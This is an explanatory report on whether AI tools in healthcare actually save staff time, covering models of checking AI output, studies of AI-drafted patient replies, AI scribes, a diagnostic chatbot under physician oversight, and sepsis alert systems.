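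In this model, reading the transcript is worthwhile only if the AI errs in more than about 1.2% of calls. Above that level, a nurse who checks optimally reads less as the AI improves, so the share of calls with a missed error stays at about 1.2%. The improvement would shorten checks without benefiting patients. But this result depends on the assumption that a long enough search will find any error. If the patient misheard the question, the nurse might not discover this from the transcript, however long they spent reading it.

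### When the worker decides how much to check

A hospital can work out the best reading time, but on a busy shift the nurse decides how carefully to read. In Huang and colleagues' model, the source of the earlier payoffs for a worker who can't spot AI errors, the worker chooses the probability *d* of delegating the task to AI and the effort *s* to put into checking, each between 0 and 1.

A *detection function*, φ(*s*), gives the chance that checking effort *s* catches an AI error. It rises from zero and then flattens out, because workers find the obvious errors first. The default version is φ(*s*) = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + 2α*s*), where α is the worker's skill at checking.

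A task can succeed in three ways: the worker does it correctly, the AI does it correctly, or the AI gets it wrong and the worker notices and redoes it correctly. In simplified notation, with *W* and *A* for the success rates of the worker and the AI:

Chance of success = (1 − *d*)*W* + *dA* + *d*(1 − *A*)φ(*s*)*W*

If *H* is the cost of doing the task by hand, *V*(*s*) is the cost of checking and the AI itself costs nothing:

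Cost to the worker = (1 − *d*)*H* + *d*[*V*(*s*) + (1 − *A*)φ(*s*)*H*]

The square brackets contain the same terms as the break-even rule: checking time, plus the error rate times the detection rate times the time to redo the work. The worker and the employer then each weigh effort against success and failure, using their stakes given earlier.

Both formulas are linear in *d*, so each extra bit of delegation brings the same gain or loss as the last. The worker therefore delegates every time if doing so brings a gain, and never otherwise. This is why the worker switches suddenly between working by hand, delegating with a check and delegating without one.

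Take a fast worker, for whom the task costs 1 unit by hand. With the default figures, if this worker's best effort at checking would catch 41% of AI errors, the worker does everything by hand. If it would catch 42%, the worker delegates everything and puts about three-quarters of full effort into checking:

| | By hand | Delegating and checking |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 75% | 74.3% |
| Effort, including redoing | 1.00 | 0.88 |
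| Value to the worker | 3.50 | 3.52 |
| Value to the employer | 7.20 | 7.05 |

The worker accepts slightly more failures in exchange for less effort, which leaves the employer worse off. Oddly, the person who is slightly better at catching errors is now worth less to the employer.

Better AI can have the same effect. Suppose an equally fast worker can't spot AI errors at all. When the AI's success rate is 65%, this worker does the task by hand. When it rises to 70%, the worker prefers to delegate without checking, and the value to the employer falls from 7.2 to 6.2 because the AI still succeeds less often than the worker. Huang and colleagues also find that tight time limits push more workers into unchecked delegation, which is worrying for a short-staffed ward.

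The switch from unchecked to checked delegation is more gradual under the default assumptions, because checking effort starts at zero and grows with skill. The switch is sudden if early checking finds little, as when a nurse must read through a long chart before learning anything useful.

Lijo saw something similar when he tested an AI reviewer on business briefs. It could look up nine lines in company accounts, and its instructions said that each lookup took 3 minutes and a missed error wasted 600. When he told it the true error rate, 96% of its reviews looked up either nothing or all nine lines, and it switched from one to the other near the rate at which a full check would start to save time. When he told it the error rate was 3% but it was really 30%, wrong figures got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when he gave it the true rate. An AI following the times in its instructions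 differs from a tired nurse, so this supports the logic of the model more than its application to hospitals.

The employer is harmed because the worker has different stakes. If both valued success, failure and effort identically, and the worker knew how good the AI was, having AI available could not leave the employer worse off. An employer could reduce this mismatch by rewarding checking directly, which in the model makes unchecked delegation rarer. But the employer has to be able to see the checking, and a signature on an AI-written note doesn't show that anyone checked it.

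### What is assumed and what is measured

Huang and colleagues chose their default figures to make the switches visible. They also fitted the model to one clinician from a study of chest X-rays, where a reading counted as a success only if it matched the experts on all 14 conditions. They measured the clinician's work in recorded time.

| Quantity | Default (all assumed) | X-ray clinician | Basis of the clinician's figure |
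|---|---|---|---|
| Worker's success rate | 75% | 44.7% | Measured |
| AI's success rate | 65% | 36.8% | Measured |
| Cost by hand | 0 to 5, lower for faster workers | 172.5 | Measured |
| Cost of running the AI | 0 | 0 | Assumed |
| Cost of checking | 0 to 1, equal to effort | 106.7 | Inferred |
| Detection rate | Depends on skill and effort | 9.3% | Inferred |
| Worker's gain and loss | 8 and 6 | 4,646 together | Inferred |
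| Employer's gain and loss | 14 and 12 | 2,787.6 and 1,858.4 | Assumed |
| Employer's share of effort cost | 0.3 | 0.5 | Assumed |
| Lowest value the employer accepts | 6.4 | 150 | Assumed |

The clinician's figures are weak evidence. They cover only 38 cases, and the percentages correspond to 14 correct readings by the AI alone and 15 by the clinician with the AI, so the detection rate of 9.3% rests on a single X-ray. The clinician took longer with the AI than without it. The AI appeared to save time only after the researchers subtracted the part of the recorded time that they attributed to entering answers. They also left out cases in which the clinician overruled a correct AI reading.

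The exercise also does not test the model's main claim, which is about what workers choose. The study assigned the clinician to read with or without AI, and the researchers calculated the clinician's stakes by assuming that the clinician already put the optimal effort into checking. With those figures, the model predicts that this clinician would prefer to work without the AI.

### From minutes to posts

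A hospital can't work out how many nurses it needs from the time saved per call, even if the AI reliably saves 7.3 minutes. Suppose ten nurses on a ward each make two calls per shift. The AI saves them nearly two and a half hours in total, but each nurse gains only about 15 minutes. The ward still needs all ten to give medicines, turn patients and answer call bells.

A central team that makes 200 calls a day and does nothing else would spend 2,400 minutes on them by hand, or five eight-hour shifts. With AI, reading and redoing would take 934 minutes, just under two shifts. The same saving per call could then remove three of the five posts, at least in theory.

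Hospital managers met this problem long before AI. *The Savings Illusion*, a New England Journal of Medicine article by Rauh, Wadsworth and colleagues, examined why years of work on efficiency had not measurably reduced costs. HealthExec's summary of the article gives Rauh's example that when an operation takes 15 minutes less, the hospital still pays for the same equipment and salaried staff. According to AJMC's *Does Quality Improvement Save Money*, Rauh and colleagues thought that a hospital wouldn't save much unless a nursing unit had considerably fewer patients or closed. Otherwise, the freed time generally becomes capacity to treat more people, which may be very good for patients on a waiting list but isn't substitution.

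Automating a small task also has to save enough money to cover the cost of the system. *Beyond AI Exposure* gives the example of a bakery where five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. Automating this would save about $14,000 a year, less than a computer vision system would cost. The paper estimates that, at early 2024 costs, only 23% of the wages paid for such visual tasks were worth automating. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* puts the figure at up to 88% if suppliers offer shared services to whole industries at competitive prices. General-purpose AI has since made many systems cheaper to adopt, but even with a cheap system the bakery would find it hard to cut its wage bill, because the time saved adds up to 0.3 of a baker, spread over five people.

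An employer usually has to rearrange the work before saved minutes add up to whole posts. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps. When AI does several consecutive steps, a person checks only the last result. If the steps that suit AI are scattered among steps that need a person, each AI step needs its own check and the gain is smaller. Among workflows in the paper's data with the same share of steps suited to AI, AI did fewer of those steps when they were more scattered, which fits the model. However, a language model supplied the order of the steps for some of the data.

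If AI does three steps in a row and gets each right 95% of the time, with independent errors, it gets all three right only 86% of the time. The model also assumes that checking the final result takes the same effort however many steps led to it. That seems optimistic for a clinical note, since a reader may not notice that the AI failed to ask about chest pain two steps earlier.

Demirer and colleagues treat jobs as fixed in the short run. Later, the employer can redraw them, for example by moving all the follow-up calls from the wards to a central team. But every new boundary between jobs adds a handover, and the central nurse reading the transcript has never met the patient. Suppose this nurse catches 50% of the AI's errors instead of 70%. The staff time saved would rise slightly, from 7.3 minutes a call to 7.5, because the nurse would redo fewer calls. But if each missed error causes 300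 minutes of harm, the net saving would fall from 6.1 minutes a call to 1.5.

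## Reviewing messages, notes and care plans written by AI

Text should be among the easiest clinical outputs to check. A draft message or note fits on a screen, the reviewer is usually the person who would otherwise have written it, and much of the evidence is in the record or fresh in the reviewer's memory. Hospital record systems also log how long clinicians spend on each message and note, so we can compare the break-even rule with measured times.

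Suppose a patient writes that her ankles have swollen since she started a new blood pressure tablet, and asks whether to stop taking it. The AI drafts a friendly reply: swelling is a common side effect, so she should keep taking the tablet, put her feet up and call if it gets worse. A nurse who reviews the draft has to:

1. Read the patient's message and the draft.
2. Compare the draft with the chart. Which tablet is it, at what dose, and does she have heart or kidney disease?
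3. Look for what is missing. The draft doesn't ask whether she is breathless or whether only one leg is swollen, which could point to heart failure or a blood clot.
4. Edit the draft.
5. Sign it and send it.

A doctor reviewing a visit note does much the same, but compares the note mostly with their own memory of the visit. In both cases, only the editing shows in the text, so the number of words a reviewer changes is a poor guide to how much work the review took.

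### Draft replies to patients

In a five-week pilot in the summer of 2023, 162 clinicians at Stanford had GPT-4 draft replies to their patients' messages. Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, compared the pilot with an earlier five-week period. When a draft was available, clinicians started from it only 20% of the time on average. Replies took about four and a half minutes both before and during the pilot, with no significant change in reading or writing time.

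The results differ by profession. In this table, doctors include advanced practice practitioners, such as nurse practitioners. The last column is the net promoter score, which is the percentage of users who would warmly recommend the tool minus the percentage who wouldn't.

| Stanford group | Clinicians | Drafts used | Change in reading time | Change in writing time | Net promoter score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
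| Primary care doctors | 83 | 15% | +5 seconds | +4 seconds | 13 |
| Primary care nurses | 4 | 11% | −6 seconds | −22 seconds | −60 |
| Primary care pharmacists | 8 | 44% | +50 seconds | +5 seconds | 71 |
| Digestive and liver doctors | 58 | 24% | +19 seconds | +1 second | −19 |
| Digestive and liver nurses | 10 | 29% | −50 seconds | +40 seconds | 50 |

The pharmacists used the drafts most and liked them best, although their replies took nearly a minute longer. The primary care nurses got faster but disliked the tool. There were only 14 nurses and 8 pharmacists, and their times varied widely, so these changes in speed may well be due to chance. Still, it would be unwise to judge whether a tool saves clinicians time by how much they like it.

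Nurses in Colorado were much keener than doctors on AI-drafted replies to patients. *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024) reports on nine clinics where staff used 12% of 21,323 drafts. In a survey, 11 of the 12 nurses agreed that they could reply more quickly, compared with 20 of the 43 doctors and advanced practitioners. Eight of the 12 nurses saw minimal risk of giving incorrect information, compared with 12 of the 43 in the other group. The survey recorded opinions, and nobody timed the replies. English and colleagues suggest that the doctors may get the harder messages. When one patient wrote about a thin yellowish discharge from one nostril, the draft raised the possibility of a leak of fluid from around the brain, which might have suited a neurosurgery clinic but wasn't relevant in the clinic that received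 the message.

In a San Diego trial that timed physicians, Tai-Seale and colleagues gave AI-drafted replies to one group of primary care physicians immediately and to a second group later, with 70 other physicians as a comparison. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that physicians with access to the drafts spent longer reading, took as long as before to write, and sent longer replies.

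A later Dutch study, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025), broke down the time 100 physicians in Groningen spent on 919 replies. The times are medians, so the parts don't add up exactly to the totals.

| How the physician replied | Replies | Reading | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started from a blank page | 390 | 34 seconds | 88 seconds | 157 seconds |
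| Started from the draft, kept little of it | 302 | 54 seconds | 100 seconds | 171 seconds |
| Started from the draft, kept a good part | 227 | 53 seconds | 74 seconds | 153 seconds |

Physicians who kept a good part of the draft wrote faster, but they spent almost all of the time saved on extra reading. These replies covered only a quarter of the messages. In more than half of the cases where physicians started from the draft, they discarded most of it, and those replies took the longest.

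The comparison may hide some of the time physicians spent reviewing drafts. The screen showed the draft next to the patient's message, so physicians who chose a blank page had probably glanced at the draft first. The clock also started when the physician last opened the message. If a physician read the message, looked something up in the chart and then reopened the message, the log may not have included the time spent in the chart.

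These pilots used GPT-4, which is far behind current models, and better drafts should need less editing. But later evidence hasn't overturned the early results. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies published between 2023 and 2025. In real clinics, few clinicians used the drafts, and nearly all who did edited them. Time savings were inconsistent, but many clinicians felt less burdened.

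### Why slower reading can feel like relief

A clinician given an AI draft has to read it as well as the patient's message, and judge whether the draft is right. That takes time, but it may be less tiring than writing a kind refusal from scratch after an evening of answering patients. In San Diego, physicians kept the pleasantries from the drafts and changed the substance. In another pilot in Hu and colleagues' review, 72% of clinicians thought the tool could reduce mental effort, but only 41% thought it could reduce time in the inbox.

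At Stanford, clinicians' average score for mental workload fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale during the pilot, and they also reported less exhaustion. It's hard to credit all of this to the drafts, because clinicians used them for only about a fifth of the replies where they could have, fewer than half completed both surveys, and there was no comparison group. Some of the improvement may come from the novelty of the tool, or from clinicians feeling that someone was finally addressing their inbox workload.

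Even so, a hospital could reasonably pay for a tool that makes the work less exhausting. It shouldn't assume, though, that it will then need fewer nursing or medical hours.

### Notes from recorded visits

An *AI scribe* records the conversation between a clinician and a patient, transcribes it and drafts the note. The clinician reviewing the note was in the room, so checking it should be easier than checking a message. Microsoft advertised that its scribe, DAX, saves an average of five minutes per visit.

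In a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, 238 physicians in 14 specialties used DAX, used a rival scribe called Nabla, or worked as usual. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that the physicians didn't strongly agree that the AI's notes were at least as good as their own, and that they occasionally found clinically significant errors. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that time spent on notes changed only modestly, and that only one of the two products did better than usual care. However, *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* reports that both products improved physicians' well-being in a trial of the two.

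Studies without random assignment mostly find savings of about a minute per note. A before-and-after study of 332 physicians using a scribe called Abridge found a saving of 57 seconds. But note times can also fall for reasons other than the scribe. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* describes a large medical group where time per note fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes for scribe users, and from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes for colleagues without one. If the users would have sped up as much as their colleagues anyway, the scribe saved them 12 seconds per note rather than 30.

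The largest comparison covers 8,581 clinicians at five US institutions, of whom 1,809 adopted an AI scribe. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* reports Rotenstein and colleagues' finding that adopters' documentation time fell by 16 minutes per eight scheduled hours, about 3% of the working day, relative to the change among non-adopters. Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* that savings of this size are unlikely to fully explain why burnout falls when clinicians get scribes. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days, though that study had no comparison group.

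Saving time on notes doesn't necessarily let clinicians see many more patients or do less work after hours. Adopters in the five-institution study saw about half a patient more per week. *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* (Pearlman, Wan and colleagues, 2025) compared 125 scribe users in Chicago with 478 similar clinicians. The users spent less time on notes, but their appointments were no shorter, they did as much documentation after hours, and they saw no more patients.

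Clinicians are poor judges of how much time AI scribes save them. *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians' impressions with computer logs. Of 252 physicians who had adopted a scribe, 86.5% believed that it reduced their documentation time. The logged average did fall, from 22.2 to 17.3 minutes per scheduled hour, but the time physicians felt they had saved was not significantly associated with the time they had actually saved. In the study's model, a physician whose documentation time hadn't changed had a 31% chance of reporting a "significant" decrease, compared with only 42.5% for one who saved 20 minutes per scheduled hour.

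The time it takes to edit an AI-written note varies widely. *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care* describes an orthopaedic office with 68 patients, where the physician took 55 seconds to edit the AI's note and 81 seconds to document a visit without it. O'Kane and colleagues report a mean of 4.5 minutes per draft in simulated visits, nearly as long as physicians in the large medical group spent on a note before they had a scribe. The simulated visits may have been more complicated. Clinicians may also check more carefully when they know the notes are being studied. If so, some of the time saved in ordinary clinics comes from lighter checking.

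O'Kane and colleagues cite figures showing that the AI made up 1.47% of the sentences in its notes and wrongly left out 3.45% of the sentences in the conversations. Reviewers classed 44% of the invented sentences as serious enough to change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. At those rates, four 40-sentence notes would contain about one such sentence. These figures don't measure how often reviewers notice the errors, but missing sentences are probably harder to spot than invented ones, especially if the doctor reviews all the notes at the end of the day.

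Several of the studies that found time savings also found longer notes. A doctor saves time by not deleting three unnecessary paragraphs, but every colleague who later opens the note has to read them. The logs include the time the first doctor saves but not the extra time colleagues spend reading.

### Moving the secretary's work to the doctor

The time saved also depends on who did the writing before. For two years, Silja Vase followed doctors, secretaries and IT staff at a Danish hospital that used speech recognition to transcribe dictated notes. The University of Copenhagen's *AI was supposed to ease doctors' workload* (2026) summarises her findings. Medical secretaries used to type up the doctors' dictation. With the new system, the doctors corrected the transcripts themselves, and each stopped to fix an error more than 40 times per shift on average.

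The doctors also inherited work that hadn't been recognised as part of typing. Secretaries used to book the X-rays and tests mentioned in a note while transcribing it. Some doctors ended up printing out records and marking them with a special code so that a secretary could make the bookings later. The doctors' corrections were also supposed to improve the software, but the doctors couldn't see whether they did. A technical fault kept one department's corrections from reaching the supplier for a year without anyone noticing.

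Speech recognition of this kind only transcribes what a doctor dictates, so its error rate is not a good guide to a modern scribe's. But better software wouldn't have booked the X-rays. In the break-even rule, the "time by hand" here was a secretary's, but the checking is done by a doctor, whose time costs more. The hospital could lose money even if the work took fewer minutes in total.

### Nurses' charting

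The timings for visit notes don't transfer easily to nurses on a ward. *Beyond human ears* notes that most scribe projects have focused on physicians. In a study it cites, 45 clinicians, including some nurse practitioners, saved a median of 2.6 minutes per appointment. But nurse practitioners see patients by appointment, much as doctors do. Ward nurses record blood pressures, dressing changes, patient turns and urine output, often without saying any of it aloud. They would have to describe this work as they did it for an AI scribe to help.

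The existing record is also a poor baseline. According to a nursing study that O'Kane and colleagues cite, half of the patient problems that came up in conversation, and a fifth of the interventions, were never recorded. A scribe that captured them would give nurses more to check than they used to write. Charting might then take longer even as the record improved, so a ward that measured only charting time would consider the tool a failure.

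The Stanford and Colorado results for nurses cover only messages, so they don't show how much time, if any, AI drafts would save on charting. To find out, a ward would have to time its own nurses, including the minutes they spend looking for what the draft left out.

### Plans drafted after an AI interviews the patient

Reviewing becomes more ambitious when the AI has also questioned the patient and proposed a diagnosis and treatment. Google tested this with a system called guardrailed AMIE, which Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. It works as follows:

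1. The AI interviews the patient by text chat. A second AI program checks each reply before it goes out and removes any individual medical advice.
2. The AI writes a note with the patient's account, any measurements, a list of likely diagnoses and a plan. It also drafts a message telling the patient what to do next.
3. A doctor reads these beside the full transcript, edits them, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

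Actors played patients in 60 invented cases. For each case, a less experienced primary care doctor and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant also interviewed the patient under the same restrictions. Experienced doctors then reviewed all the notes without knowing who or what had written them.

Reviewing the AI's work took doctors about 40% less time than a full text consultation. This could be a much bigger saving than any draft reply has produced, because the AI took over the interview as well as the writing. However, the figure for full consultations comes from an earlier study with different doctors. Typing is also slower than talking, so the saving over an ordinary visit may be smaller. The reviewing doctors didn't accept the AI's message in 6.7% of cases, and if each of those patients then needed a full consultation, the saving would drop to about 33%.

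Independent physicians preferred the AI's cases to those of both human groups. The AI's first-choice diagnosis was right in 81.7% of cases, compared with 53.3% for the doctors and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. But the reviewers' edits improved the AI's diagnoses in only 6.7% of cases and made them worse in 21.7%, which casts doubt on the review as a safeguard. The reviewers consistently corrected wrong details that they could look up in the transcript, but did less well when they replaced the AI's judgement with their own.

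Doctors' reviews may still be useful. The reviewers had no training in the task and couldn't question the patient, and they may have had good reasons for edits that the independent physicians marked down. But they found the work mentally demanding, partly because the AI's notes were so long. The 40% saving might not last if a hospital asked doctors to do this all day.

AMIE has since interviewed 100 real patients before urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*). A physician watched every chat live and never had to stop one. On three occasions the physician added a remark, once because AMIE had treated a past operation as upcoming. The patient's own clinician then received the transcript and a summary.

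AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual one in 90% of cases. Independent physicians judged its treatment plans to be about as safe as the clinicians' own, but less practical and less cost-effective. The clinicians said that the summaries helped them prepare, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they said they had no chance to read either the summary or the transcript before the visit. This mattered little in the study because they were about to see the patient anyway, but if a doctor's reading had replaced the visit, no doctor would have checked those 16 cases.

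The Boston study tested safety rather than savings, and it used more labour than ordinary care because one physician watched the chat and a second clinician saw the patient. Having a doctor review the case later, perhaps without ever speaking to the patient, is cheaper, but the evidence for that arrangement comes from actors playing patients.

### Which drafts save time

Good AI drafts don't necessarily save time. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI-written reports on how well patients with chronic diseases were following their treatment. They rated the reports about as good as their own and changed only about 8% of the content, but didn't feel they had saved time. They were responsible for every statement, so they also had to check the content they didn't change.

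The orthopaedic physician had an easier job because they had just examined the patient and still remembered most of the evidence needed to check the note. A summary of a long chart is at the other extreme, because checking it properly requires reading the chart. Such a summary saves a lot of time only for readers who trust it enough to use it without reading the chart. In *The Daily Dose* (2026), staff in a radiation oncology department estimated that AI summaries saved them a combined total of about 560 minutes a day, but these perceived savings didn't always correspond to less time spent reviewing charts.

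The time a scribe saves also depends on how long notes took to write before. In San Francisco, most of the measured savings came from the physicians who had been slowest at documentation. A doctor who already writes a tidy note in a minute has almost nothing to gain from even a very good scribe. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* reports a saving of 73 seconds per patient in an emergency department where notes without a scribe took over four minutes. That would be 24 minutes over a shift of 20 patients.

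Short drafts may help more than long ones. When physicians in Groningen kept a good part of a short draft, they took 117 seconds to send a reply of about 35 words. When they wrote from scratch, they took 157 seconds to send about the same number of words. With long drafts, they took 198 seconds and sent 91 words. Only 53 replies were based on short drafts, and those patients may have asked simpler questions, but a hospital could easily test whether short drafts help more by telling the AI to be brief.

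AI drafts may save doctors the most time by letting nurses answer messages that would otherwise go to a doctor. Nine of the 12 Colorado nurses said the drafts let them handle more messages without forwarding them. At Stanford, a primary care doctor took about three and a half minutes to answer a message, so each one a nurse can handle alone would save far more of a doctor's time than a draft does. But the nurse would be checking an answer that used to need a doctor. In the swollen ankle example, the nurse would have to know, without help from the draft, to ask about the other leg.

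## Checking AI alerts, phone calls and assessments at the bedside

Alerts and assessments are harder to check than drafts, because some of the evidence can be found only by examining the patient. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that he can sometimes see a patient is doing badly when neither the lab results nor the monitor shows it.

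Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, also miss some problems, partly because they are less accurate on darker skin. Nogueira and Gleason, in *AI is making nurses second-guess their expertise*, cite research on patients whose oximeter readings were normal when their oxygen was actually low. Nurses were 48% more likely to record contacting a doctor or other provider in the four hours before such a reading, apparently because they had noticed something the device did not detect.

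A check on a patient also goes out of date within hours, and a second opinion means taking the patient's blood pressure, looking at the skin and asking the same questions again. Checking then takes about as long as doing the assessment by hand, so under the break-even rule AI saves no time.

### When two nurses check one drug

Hospitals were paying for bedside checks long before AI. Many require a second nurse to confirm the patient's identity and the details of a high-risk drug before the first nurse gives it. This check should be easier than checking an assessment, since most of the evidence is on the label, the order and the patient's wristband.

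Having a second nurse check high-risk doses still takes a good deal of time. If a ward gives 40 such doses a day and each takes three minutes of the second nurse's time, that adds up to two hours a day, not counting the time spent finding a free colleague. Craig Cedotal, a children's cancer nurse in Oakland, told the magazine of the union National Nurses United that chemotherapy involves many hours of preparation and double-checking before the child arrives. He said the hospital's staffing software doesn't count this work.

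*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most studies comparing the two hadn't established whether the second nurse checked independently. This matters because, according to a later review, *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, some nurses make only a "primed" check, confirming what a colleague has already told them instead of working out the answer themselves. Nurses also skip the check because of interruptions, heavy workloads or the lack of a second nurse. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with deliberate errors for staff to find, participants completed a median of only one of the seven double-check items.

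Some evidence favours double-checking. *Incidence and root causes of medication errors by anesthetists*, a survey in eight Ethiopian teaching hospitals, found a higher risk of errors among anaesthetists who didn't always double-check their drugs. It also cites an American trial in which double-checked doses had fewer errors. An Italian survey, *Medical error in neonatal units*, is harder to interpret. Units that double-checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors as units that double-checked all drugs. But units with no double-check weren't clearly worse than the units that checked all drugs. If the checks explained the difference, units with no double-check should have reported frequent errors most often. Perhaps units with more errors introduced checks for their riskiest drugs, or units that check selectively are better at reporting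 errors.

A second signature is therefore weak evidence of how often checkers catch errors. Reading an AI's risk score before examining the patient can also influence a nurse's judgment. Researchers have studied this problem by showing clinicians misleading predictions.

### How many visits for each true alert

Even accurate software can produce mostly false alerts when the problem it looks for is rare. In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 20 will deteriorate. The software flags 80% of the patients who will deteriorate (its *sensitivity*) and raises no alert for 90% of those who won't (its *specificity*).

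1. Of the 20 patients who will deteriorate, the software flags 16 and misses 4.
2. Of the other 980, it wrongly flags 10%, or 98.
3. Nurses therefore receive 114 alerts, of which 16 are true. The *positive predictive value*, the share of alerts that turn out to be true, is 14%.
4. If each alert takes 5 minutes to check, the nurses spend 570 minutes, or 9.5 hours. That is about 36 minutes for each true case.

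Changing one figure at a time shows which matter most:

| Invented scenario | True alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value | Checking time | Time per true case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 16 | 98 | 14% | 9.5 hours | 36 minutes |
| Sensitivity of 95% | 19 | 98 | 16% | 9.8 hours | 31 minutes |
| Specificity of 95% | 16 | 49 | 25% | 5.4 hours | 20 minutes |
| 100 patients deteriorate | 80 | 90 | 47% | 14.2 hours | 11 minutes |

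The software is the same in the first and last rows, but the patients in the last row are sicker. The same model can therefore be useful in intensive care and frustrating on a general ward.

Thirty-six minutes is little time to spend finding a patient who would otherwise have died, but nurses find many deteriorating patients without software. If they would have spotted 12 of the 16 just as early, the 9.5 hours produced early warning for only four patients, at nearly two and a half hours each.

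Whether alerts save labour depends on what nurses did before. If nobody made these extra visits, alerts can only add work. But the University of California describes a period when every emergency patient could face a demanding sepsis protocol, with fluids and repeated checks of vital signs. Its nurses say an AI model now helps them weed out patients who aren't seriously at risk. There, a false alert creates no more work for a nurse than the old protocol did, and each patient the model correctly rules out saves work.

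### The record of Epic's sepsis model

Epic, which makes electronic record systems, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Researchers usually rate such models by the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that the model scores a random patient who develops sepsis higher than a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing would give 0.5. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside evaluations of Epic's first version found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. One possible reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics probably suspects an infection already, so an alert based on the order comes too late to help.

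Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can tune to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The new version was better at all four, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When the alert threshold at each site was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged by the new version developed sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version.

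| New version, at 60% sensitivity | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Patients flagged per true case | 8 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| High scores per correct warning of sepsis within four hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
| Median head start on clinicians, true cases | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

The second and third rows differ so much because the model scores each patient every 15 minutes. The second row counts a patient once, no matter how many high scores follow. The third row counts every high score, and treats it as correct only if sepsis began within four hours. If a nurse spent five minutes checking each of those scores, it would take between two and nearly six hours to find one correct warning.

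Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts, for example for eight hours, so that nurses don't have to check every one. This greatly reduces the work, but it relies on the first check staying valid. A patient correctly judged well at noon could develop sepsis at 5 p.m. without setting off another alert.

The best argument for the model is how early its alerts come. At Michigan, half of the true alerts came at least seven hours before anyone ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. However, clinicians were receiving the new version's alerts during the study, so the alerts may have prompted some of these orders. The model may not have flagged patients any earlier than clinicians would have noticed them on their own.

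At this threshold the model also misses 40% of cases, so nurses have to keep looking for sepsis in patients it hasn't flagged. The 60% detection rate was calculated without patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

Hospitals can't simply copy each other's settings, because the threshold score that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. In August 2025, 95 organisations with a total of 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

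Epic told Scientific American that studies in clinical settings had found better outcomes with its model. Sepsis alerts in general may well help. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, which pooled 18 studies of mortality, found that patients had a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals had introduced alerts. Hospitals often bring in new treatment routines along with an alert, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the software.

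### False alarms on the ward

A correct alert can still lead to the wrong treatment. Adam Hart, the Nevada nurse, refused to give fluids to a patient who may well have had sepsis. He had to check both whether the alert was right and whether the standard response under the hospital's protocol was safe for this patient. The hospital responded that AI is one of many tools that support its staff's judgement and don't supersede it. But the charge nurse had insisted on the fluids even after Hart raised the problem.

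In 2023, UC Davis Health in California equipped its bone marrow transplant unit with the BioButton, a chest-worn sensor that continuously measured heart rate, temperature and breathing. Nurses had trouble interpreting its alerts. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there and a union representative, told Scientific American that the alerts were vague and that nurses often found nothing wrong when they followed them up. A nurse who knows only that "something changed" has to do a broad assessment instead of starting with a specific sign, such as faster breathing.

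Managers told the nurses that the sensor could help detect bleeding in the brain early. Beebe pointed out that slurred speech, poor balance or difficulty waking the patient usually comes first, and the sensor measured none of these. The hospital dropped the device after about a year. Beebe said nurses noticed problems in the sickest patients much faster than the sensor did. UC Davis said only that the alerts had no clear advantage over its existing monitoring.

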